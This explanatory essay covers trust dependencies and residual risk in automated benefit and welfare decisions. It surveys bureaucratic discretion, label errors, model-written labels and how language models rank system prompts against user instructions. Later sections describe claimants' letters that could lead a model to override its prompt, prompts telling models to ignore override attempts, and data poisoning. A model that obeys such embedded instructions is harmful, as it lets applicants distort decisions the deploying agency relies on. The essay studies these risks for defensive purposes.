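# Trust Dependencies and Residual Risk in AI Decision Pipelines

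## How a human decision becomes a pipeline

An AI decision pipeline is the chain of data, models, instructions, rules and checks that turns a case, such as a loan application, tax return or benefit claim, into a decision. Clerks or caseworkers used to make most of these decisions. Governments have run simple versions of these pipelines since the 1960s. Newer ones often include a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can read a document and answer in prose. An organisation that builds a pipeline stops relying on one person's judgement and relies instead on training data, written instructions, coded rules and the numbers managers use to judge the system, and on the people who produced each of these.

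### What the official supplied

Research on this exchange began in public administration, long before language models. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) examines street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because no rulebook settles every case. Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* describes how these officials interpret vague directives, strike compromises between competing values and decide who comes first when there is not enough for everyone.

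Besides giving an answer, the official establishes the facts, interprets the rule, notices unusual cases, and can be held responsible for the result. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes all four in two Dutch agencies before automation. Officials who awarded student grants had to establish whether an applicant was poor enough, and when the parents ran a small shop and kept no proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Some telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Officials also decided whether a student's parents counted as "unwilling to pay", which changed the size of the grant. In traffic enforcement, a police officer who stopped a speeding car could let the driver off with a warning, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. A superior signed off each grant, and in later decades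 a citizen could challenge such a decision in an administrative court.

The same freedom let officials be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials gave women smaller grants than men because women could sew their own clothes.

### Where the discretion goes

Bovens and Zouridis follow these agencies through three forms. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide, and computers at most store and print. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the software largely determines the decision. By the early 1980s, a Dutch grants officer could only accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail, clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student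 objected. In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, so the clerks go too, and most of the remaining staff build systems, manage them or run the help desk. For speeding, a camera now photographs the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine. The driver can no longer get a reduction because of the missing road sign, since the law does not permit one and the agency has nobody equipped to consider it.

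Automation shifts discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Whoever turns a statute into algorithms and decision trees has to choose definitions and decide what vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis therefore call system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. For instance, the designers of the student-finance software built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A caseworker who made the same mistake would have affected only their own caseload. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) likewise describes how a relatively small number of designers and data analysts now hold discretion that large numbers of officials used to share.

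Automated decisions also rely on facts collected by other agencies. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year, without an official making enquiries. A municipality registers a birth, the record prompts a child-benefit application, and the outcome passes to another body that pays a means-tested supplement. Agencies reuse one another's data even when the definitions only roughly match. They mostly don't check the substance of the data and expect citizens to report errors. In some of the systems, nobody can delete a coded entry even after the decision behind it has been overturned, and staff can only attach a note saying that the entry is wrong.

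An Australian case shows how much depended on the official's enquiries. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the welfare agency used to match tax records against benefit records, after which staff investigated some of the mismatches until they were satisfied that the person had been overpaid. From 2015 a new system, which became notorious as "robodebt", sent a letter based on the match alone and raised a debt if the recipient did not reply. The matching assumed that people earn their income evenly over the year, which is often false for people with irregular work. The government eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and cancel over A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts.

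Many systems cannot handle unusual cases. Dedyaev (2026) observes in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an official could relax a rule for one person, but relaxing a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses to let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm leaves out. These clauses help people who know their case is unusual and are prepared to argue it.

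Language models complicate this account. The older software needed if/then rules, and a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is hard to turn into such rules. With a language model, staff can state the vague criterion in plain words and let the model apply it. This returns some discretion to the individual case, but the model exercises it instead of an official. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, point out that the model brings none of a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. They placed ten models in mock public-service workspaces full of records, with tools for opening and writing files. Under open-ended instructions, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but wrote a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but opened the substantive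 records in only half. Most of the ten models were small or are now well behind the best systems, so these rates should not be applied to current models. Results also varied more between models than between instructions, which is a good reason for an agency to test the particular model it means to buy.

Answerability is the hardest of the four to assign. Caetano and colleagues compare the lines of authority with and without AI. In an ordinary organisation, the board instructs managers and managers instruct front-line staff. With AI, managers instruct developers who may not know the business, and the developers specify an objective from which software derives the detailed rules. An auditor who would once have asked a clerk for reasons may find none on record. Zouridis and colleagues studied two old Dutch systems and found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules. Ministers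 and senior managers are still formally in charge, so someone is responsible for a rule that nobody in the organisation can identify. Buying in the model adds a second organisation, the provider, which builds or supplies the AI system. The organisation that uses the system to make decisions is the deployer.

### Trust dependencies and residual risk

A trust dependency is something that must work as assumed for the decision to be right, whether or not anyone has checked it. A child-benefit office depends on the municipal birth register even if no one there has ever thought about it. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners at ten organisations that develop, deploy or use language models. Their preliminary finding was that people trust not only the finished model but also many separate components,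 such as training datasets, output filters and monitoring tools, and the organisations behind them. A pipeline may well have other dependencies, since interviews cover only those that people can talk about.

Computer security distinguishes between trusted and trustworthy parts of a system. A part is trusted if its failure can make the decision wrong, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. Every trusted part adds a way for the decision to go wrong, so the term is closer to a warning than to the compliment it is in ordinary speech. An employer's payroll file becomes trusted when its figures settle a claim, whether or not anyone has audited it. *Trusting in computer systems* (Harbison, 1997) suggested that trust is "not the result of knowledge but a substitute for it". An organisation that does not want to rely on a part without such knowledge can gather evidence about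 it or rearrange the pipeline so that the decision no longer depends on it.

In risk management, inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces before its managers take specific action to reduce it, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, count only risk responses that an organisation has both documented and performed, so a safeguard that exists only in a policy document does not count as reducing risk. How much residual risk is acceptable is a separate question with its own formal definitions.

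### An invented benefit-claims pipeline

Suppose that an agency pays a means-tested benefit and receives 10,000 claims a month, 9,000 from people who are eligible and 1,000 from people who are not. (A real agency would not know those last two figures, which is a large part of its difficulty.)

Claimants upload payslips, bank statements and letters. A language model reads the documents and fills in a short record of income, savings and household. Agency staff have stated the criteria, such as what counts as income or who belongs to a household, in the model's system prompt, a set of standing text instructions that it receives before it sees the case. The record then goes to a policy engine, software that applies explicit, coded rules to facts and returns allow, deny or escalate. In this example, the engine compares the record with the benefit's thresholds and, to keep the counting simple,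 escalates nothing. A caseworker reviews every refusal before the letter goes out, while approvals go straight to payment. Managers decide whether to keep or withdraw the system based on its evaluation metrics, the numbers used to judge whether a pipeline is good enough to deploy or keep running.

Before the caseworker's review, the pipeline wrongly refuses 180 eligible claims a month and wrongly approves 100 ineligible ones.

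| Claims per month, before review | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Not eligible | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,920 | 1,080 | 10,000 |

That makes 280 wrong decisions in 10,000, or 2.8%. The error rate depends on which cases are counted. An eligible claimant has a 2% chance of being wrongly refused, and an ineligible one has a 10% chance of getting the money. The caseworker sees only the 1,080 refusals, of which one in six is wrong.

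The review can correct only wrong refusals, because wrong approvals never reach the caseworker. A caseworker who caught all 180 wrong refusals and never reversed a correct one would reduce the total to 100 errors, while one who agreed with every refusal would leave it at 280. Researchers have measured the error rates of real reviewers. A careless reviewer could even increase the total by overturning correct refusals.

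Adding the two kinds of error together also hides who bears the consequences. A wrong refusal harms someone who needed the money, while a wrong approval costs the state money. Dedyaev, who compared six US welfare systems, concludes that the decisive feature of such a system is who bears the consequences of its errors. Los Angeles County's homelessness-prevention programme deliberately leaves them with the state. Michigan's MiDAS, built to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of recipients, and reversing this took nine years and a $20 million settlement. The two systems did different jobs, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause, but the contrast is still a reason to keep the 180 and the 100 in separate columns.

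### Comparison with the human process

To judge whether 280 errors a month is many, we need to know how many the agency's caseworkers would have made on the same 10,000 claims. Automation can reduce risk as well as move it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson from 2000, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems (programs that encode the rules of a field) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. If that pattern holds more widely, a half-automated process with a person at the end is not necessarily the cautious choice. Zouridis and colleagues also credit the Dutch systems with speeding up decisions and removing the prejudices of individual officials, though they find that hard cases are treated with less understanding.

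Human discretion is uneven in ways that agencies seldom measure. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) combines a mathematical model with records from a homelessness service, where caseworkers could override the official priority order when they judged that someone else would benefit more. Overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This suggests that the day a household applies can affect its chances, although the pattern may be a sensible way to use a limited number of overrides, and the mix of applicants may vary through the week. Caetano and colleagues warn that an organisation that cannot audit its human decisions may be "in the dark" about their quality.

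A model's agreement with the old process is not a reliable measure of its quality either. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households in St. Louis using real assessment records. The rankings changed from run to run and from model to model, which is a defect by any standard. They also predicted caseworkers' allocations less accurately than the official scoring questionnaires, which did not predict them well either. The second result is harder to interpret, because a model whose rankings differ from the caseworkers' decisions could be correcting their mistakes or missing what they know.

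To compare the two processes fairly, the invented agency would need to run the same sample of claims through both, establish the right answer for each claim independently, and count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. It would have to do this while it still employs the caseworkers, because afterwards it would have no human process to measure.

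## Reliance on training data and labels

A trained model learns from examples. In the most common method, each example is labeled with an answer, and software adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. This process does not check whether the labels are correct. If a past claim is mistakenly labeled "not eligible", a model that learns to refuse such claims counts as a success.

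The agency in the benefit-claims example relies on labels it has never seen, which the provider used to build the language model. The agency may also supply its own labels if it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples such as old claims. Testing needs labels too, and errors in those labels distort the test score rather than the model. Before training starts, someone has to decide what the labels will record, write the question for the labellers and choose one answer where they disagree.

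### Choosing the target

Need, eligibility and honesty are hard to record, so developers often use a proxy label, which records something easier to measure. They assume that the proxy matches what it stands for in everyone the system will judge. For instance, an agency might label a refusal as correct if the claimant never appealed. Suppose nobody corrected the invented pipeline's 180 wrong refusals and 30 of the claimants appealed. The other 150 would enter the training data as examples of ineligible claimants.

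The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since sick people generally cost more and insurers keep good records of costs.

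The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but using cost as the label introduced the disparity.

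To isolate the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The models looked much more alike on ordinary measures. The total-cost model's highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and the chronic-condition model's accounted for 12.1%. A manager who compared only these two figures would probably have chosen the total-cost model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured label.

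The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination by clinical decision tools, with compliance required by May 2025, but in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) warn that its enforcement is politically uncertain. According to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the rule requires hospitals to look for risky tools only among those that take a protected characteristic as an input. A search for tools that use race would have missed the cost algorithm, which did not take race as an input.

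Developers can also compare candidate labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a metric called AEq to groups in the same dataset. AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White high-risk patients when the label was total cost, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions.

However, chronic conditions are also a proxy, because a condition counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that diagnostic labels reflect clinicians' judgement and patients' access to care. The better label reduced the gap between the record and the patient's actual health but did not close it.

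### The question put to labellers

Many rules depend on facts, so developers can ask labellers for the facts and let software draw the conclusion. For example, if labellers tick "threat" on a forum comment, the software concludes that the comment breaks the forum's rules. This assumes that people who would tick "threat" would also say that the comment broke the rules.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a list of requirements for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. A meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each rule, there were 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions.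 In the factual condition, labellers never saw the rule. They said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller ticked any of the three. In the other condition, labellers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

The factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did in all four settings, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who were shown the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present. The share of individual items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63.3% for contested meals, where at least a fifth of the labellers disagreed about the facts.

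The 3.5% does not establish that any particular comment changed, because a test at the usual 5% threshold can flag up to one comment in twenty by chance. The average shift across all 2,000 comments was still significant.

To test whether people who saw the rule judged differently because they knew more about the setting, the researchers told a third group what the facts were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school. This group's averages still differed from those of the people judging the rule. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict after the reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world. The experiment did not test this explanation. The labellers were online workers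 in the US and Canada, and the researchers chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for an ordinary caseload.

In the claims pipeline, the risk comes from vague terms. Suppose the rules count "regular support from relatives" as income. A clerk might count two birthday transfers as regular support when listing facts, but not when deciding whether to reduce someone's benefit.

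Companies differ in whether labellers reach the verdict first or last. *IPS* (2024) describes content moderation in which labellers follow a decision tree of intermediate questions to a final label, which is close to the approach Balagopalan and colleagues warn about. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, according to *VLM as Policy* (2025), experienced moderators first decide whether a video breaks the rules and only then assign a category. Recording facts separately can also help, because it shows readers where judgement enters. For *NoRA* (2026), a dataset about reasonable behaviour in filmed scenes, labellers had to list what was visible without words such as "rude" or "irresponsible", and then connect those facts to reasons for acting. The danger is in letting software turn the list of facts into a verdict without checking whether people would reach the same one.

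Whether people's verdicts should be the standard is a separate dispute. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as the right label if the aim is to automate human judgement, but they leave open whether people judge better by evaluating the facts first. An agency might prefer strict consistency to leniency that varies from clerk to clerk, but it would still have to defend that choice, because whether something is "high in sugar" is also a matter of opinion.

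Later evidence on whether language models share people's restraint is mixed. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some models responded to a rule's wording and purpose much as people did. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that models are more punitive than people toward someone who breaks a social norm, and more inclined to intervene. A model could therefore pass the first kind of test and still be too harsh in cases where people hold back.

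The layout of the screen affects how people label data. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling task with the same definitions and 3,000 tweets. Across the versions, the share of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest when the two questions appeared together on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks.

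### Merging the answers

Most training methods need one answer per example. Taking the majority answer when labelers disagree assumes that a right answer exists and that the disagreement comes from mistakes. This is true when someone misreads a date on a payslip, but less clearly so when labelers must decide whether two people who share a flat form one household, because experienced staff may interpret the same rule differently.

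When a panel of labellers is small, its decision in many close cases depends partly on who was chosen, and the model learns from those decisions. For example, if 40% of an agency's staff would call a certain household a couple, a majority of a random panel of three will do so about 35% of the time, compared with about 17% for a panel of 21.

Labels usually reach their users without a record of how people decided on them. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts, settled 21 by discussion and left ten to a third person. In the sets of posts that Bluesky had moderated, or that resembled such posts, they disagreed on 283, and the third person decided all of them. Most disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats. Anyone who receives only the final labels cannot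 tell a disputed insult from an obvious one. Organisations that use their own files as training data may have even less information. *Venire* (2024), which built a system for sending hard moderation cases to a panel, collected one label per comment for training, to match moderation logs, but needed several per comment for its test set.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a task behaves as if it has one shared answer or several valid ones. Merging labels is appropriate when there is one answer, but when there are several, developers can train a model to predict the spread of opinion instead. This prediction is less useful to the agency than to a researcher, because the agency has to pay a claim or refuse it. The agency can still use the spread to find questions that its written policy has not settled, and have someone with authority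 settle them.

### What the trained model inherits

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgements about the rule as the right answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found violations too often in every setting. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to labels about the rule improved accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.12%, although the results for comments varied a lot between training runs. The classifiers were small by present standards. The test also assumes that direct judgements are the right standard, which is disputed, so it shows that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable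 but does not show that the more lenient verdict is correct.

Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out as a dataset grows, but systematic mistakes do not, and records of past decisions are full of them. Suppose the agency fine-tunes its next model on a month of the current pipeline's uncorrected decisions. Only 280 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but 180 of those are among the 1,080 refusals, so one in six of the model's examples of an ineligible person is actually eligible. A model that reproduced every label would agree perfectly with the record while repeating all 280 mistakes.

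Correcting a decision does not necessarily correct the label. In the Dutch systems where staff could annotate a wrong entry but not delete it, the entry would still go into any training set built from the coded field. Obermeyer and colleagues list similar problems: policing models learn from recorded crime, which depends on where the police look, and hiring models learn from supervisors' ratings. Conventions can also enter the data. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* gives the example of British kidney-function estimates, which clinicians formerly adjusted for a patient's ethnicity. Any model trained on the adjusted figures takes on the assumption behind the adjustment.

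A model can also make more errors on people who seldom appear in its training examples, even if every label is correct. Suppose 450 of the 9,000 eligible claimants are paid irregularly, and the training data includes few payslips like theirs. The model wrongly refuses 90 of them, or 20%. If it also wrongly refuses 90 of the other 8,550, about 1%, the total is the same 180 and the overall rate is still 2%. The higher error rate for irregular earners is visible only if someone counts them separately. No breakdown of past claims will include people who never applied.

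Labels can also become outdated. When a legislature changes an income threshold, refusals that were correct under the old rule can become wrong training examples. *VModA* (2025), a system for moderating images, avoids training on older datasets whose labels reflect outdated standards, and instead has existing models apply the current policy directly. *VModA* notes that this also removes the risk of data poisoning, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change what a model learns. However, it removes that risk only for data the organisation would have collected itself. The provider of the underlying model also trained it on data, and a deployer that has never seen that data relies on the provider to have controlled who could change it.

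### Labels written by models

Developers increasingly use language models to write labels because this is cheaper and faster than paying people. Anyone who relies on those labels is then relying on the labelling model, its instructions, and whoever produced each of them.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how much those choices matter, using the same 3,000 tweets as Kern and colleagues. They gave seven models identical definitions and tested 12 designs, which varied whether the model answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each combination of model and design three times. Median agreement between repeated runs was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.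 Changing the design while keeping the same model reduced it to 0.76. Across all combinations, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

A developer who repeats one set-up and gets the same labels can be badly misled, because the labels also depend on the choice of model and design. The margin of error on the hate-speech rate was plus or minus 1.7 percentage points from sample size alone, and plus or minus 17.7 points when it also included the choice of model and design. Among comparable designs, the models' labels varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. No general correction is available, because batching raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. Filtering out labels with low stated confidence does not solve the problem, because asking for confidence changed the labels.

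The tweets were a hard test because Kern and colleagues had selected them to include different levels of disagreement, and hate speech is a matter of judgement. Models do much better on plainer questions. For *Same question, different history* (2026), two models recorded which claimants to a historical achievement an answer had named, and they agreed on 98.4% of 190,607 decisions. They agreed on 79.1% when they rated how much credit the answer gave on a three-level scale. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) likewise reports that simple topic labels stayed largely stable across three labelling models. An agency could reasonably start by using model-written labels for the employer's name on a payslip, and be far more careful with labels for "household".

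Models can agree on a wrong label, and they can also err in different directions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all three models tested softened strong political judgements towards neutral ones, but some avoided harmful labels while others overused them. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) reports that standard performance scores failed to detect such bias.

The largest study of the consequences is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models then available, the labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. The rate varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of ideology. These errors are in conclusions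 about groups, often close to the threshold of statistical significance, so the rates do not measure the chance of a wrong decision on one claim. The models are also at least a generation old.

On average, the way the prompt was written explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. Yet by choosing among models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Both findings can hold if no prompt style is reliably better but almost any change to the prompt or model can alter the conclusion when a result is close. For an agency, skill at writing prompts is therefore a poor substitute for checking the model's labels against human ones.

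### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to have qualified people relabel a sample from the original evidence without seeing the old labels. Kern and colleagues warn that reviewers who see a suggested answer may rely on it. A random sample of 500 decisions from the invented pipeline would contain about 14 errors, nine of them wrong refusals and five wrong approvals. A sample of 500 refusals would contain about 83 errors, and a sample of 500 approvals about six. The agency can therefore measure its wrong refusals with a fairly small sample, but it needs a much larger one to measure its wrong approvals precisely.

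Rechecking only suspicious items takes less work. VModA sent an image back to human labellers when at least three models contradicted its old label. This finds many errors per hour of work, but it misses every labelling error that the models also make. An organisation also cannot estimate its overall error rate from items chosen this way.

In Baumann and colleagues' tests, just 100 human labels used alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the mixture also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. These results depend on treating the human labels as correct. If the agency asks its relabellers the wrong question, a bigger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

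Collecting several labels per item shows which cases are contested. Balagopalan and colleagues paid online workers between about $5,100 and $7,100 for each of their four settings, but a benefits agency would need trained caseworkers. If 20 caseworkers each spent 15 minutes on each of 2,000 claims, the labeling would take 10,000 hours. It would be more sensible for an agency to get two or three labels for most claims and use larger panels only when the first few people disagree.

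Documentation is the least expensive safeguard. Balagopalan and colleagues want anyone who supplies a dataset or model to disclose the exact question labellers answered, whether it called for facts or for a judgement about a rule, and what kind of labels the test set contained. For labels written by a model, Reiter and colleagues would add the model and its version, the full prompt, the batching, the settings and the date. An agency can request all of this before it signs a contract. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* adds the question that would have mattered most in the hospital case, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

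A buyer can learn from good documentation what the labels measured, but documentation does not correct the labels or show which examples led to a particular decision, which is a harder technical problem. Documentation also depends on the provider's willingness to disclose. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for public accounts of how developers had labelled the data behind systems that judge people, and found only a few. If the provider will not answer, they recommend that the deployer at least build its own test set, with labels from people who have judged real cases under the actual rule.

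## Reliance on system prompts

An organisation that buys a language model can rarely inspect its training data, but it can write and change its own system prompt. If the claims agency's prompt does not mention rent from a lodger, the model may leave that rent out of the record, and the policy engine will then apply the correct threshold to an income that is too low. The agency also depends on instructions that other organisations wrote and that it may never see.

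### Layers and their ranking

A model usually receives instructions from at least three parties. The provider sets basic limits, partly through training and partly through its own standing instructions. The deployer adds a system prompt for the task. The user sends a request, which in the claims pipeline consists of the claimant's documents and any covering letter. If the agency buys the model through a software firm that packages it for benefits offices, that firm adds another set of instructions.

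OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its ranking of these layers in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. "Developers" means anyone who builds on the model, so the claims agency would be one. Some rules are absolute, and others are defaults that can be overridden. In the examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, no user or developer can override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but a user who asks for a comic insult can generally override the default against abuse.

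OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. A gap in the agency's prompt therefore won't necessarily stop the model. If the prompt doesn't mention lodgers, the model may decide in whatever way its training makes likely, and the agency is then relying on the provider's idea of good judgement.

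Most parties can see only their own layer, as Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power*. The agency cannot usually read the provider's standing text, the claimant sees neither, and the provider may not know that anyone is using its model to assess benefits. Asking the model does not solve this, because some prompts include instructions to keep their contents confidential. If wrong refusals suddenly rose, the agency could have trouble telling whether the cause was its own wording, a layer above it or the combination.

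### Why an instruction does not bind

A language model usually has no separate component that enforces the ranking of its instructions. The software joins the layers of instructions into one long text, with markers showing where each begins, and the model generates a reply that depends on all of it. Providers train their models to favour the higher layers, but how strongly a model does so varies. Coded rules, which the next section covers, by contrast always give the same result for the same facts.

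*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in plain prose or in JSON. Every model followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. To measure the effect of the system prompt's position, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when both were in the user's message, whereas Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software pastes the text into the user's message.

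For Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity just before it replied predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and its wording were 80% accurate. Altering that activity raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% in a test of four conflicts. So the model detects the conflict but still usually follows the user. The tests covered only format, wording and style, and most of the models were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a leading model would treat a rule about income.

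*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested larger commercial models and a wider range of rules. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4, since superseded, reached 98.3%, and Qwen 3 reached 60.4%. Models were much better at staying within permitted topics (93.8%) than at retaining specified details from a record when the system prompt required it (68.7%). The second task is closer to the work of a claims model.

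Firmer wording also raised compliance. On 99 shared test cases, average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt only stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but models then had to follow the script as well as the rule, so they may not have broken the rule itself more often.

Suppose that 200 claimants a month enclose a letter asking the agency not to count a payment that the prompt defines as income. At their benchmark rates, GPT 5.4 would follow the letter instead of the prompt in about three of these cases, and Qwen 3 in about 79. Claimants' letters will differ from the benchmark's test cases, so the agency would have to measure its own rate, but the choice of model could matter a great deal.

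### The same information in a different layer

A system prompt can also change decisions through background information that nobody intended as a rule. In 2025, Neumann and colleagues tested this on six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 demographic descriptors such as "socialist" or "Christian". They either stated the user's identity or implied it through tastes and habits, and put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. In a fifth condition, they left the identity out.

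In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to users from each group, and a classifier scored how negative the descriptions were. The measure of bias was the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group, averaged over all groups. When the user's identity was stated outright, five of the six models showed a wider gap if the statement was in the system prompt than if it was in the user's message. The gap was wider by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Each company's smaller model showed a smaller difference, and GPT-4o mini showed almost none (-0.003). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right, when the user's message gave the same identity.

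However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated who the user was. Some of the slant may therefore come from the model following that instruction. The experiment shows that a plausible way of tailoring a system prompt can distort the output, but it does not isolate the effect of moving a fact from the user's message to the system prompt.

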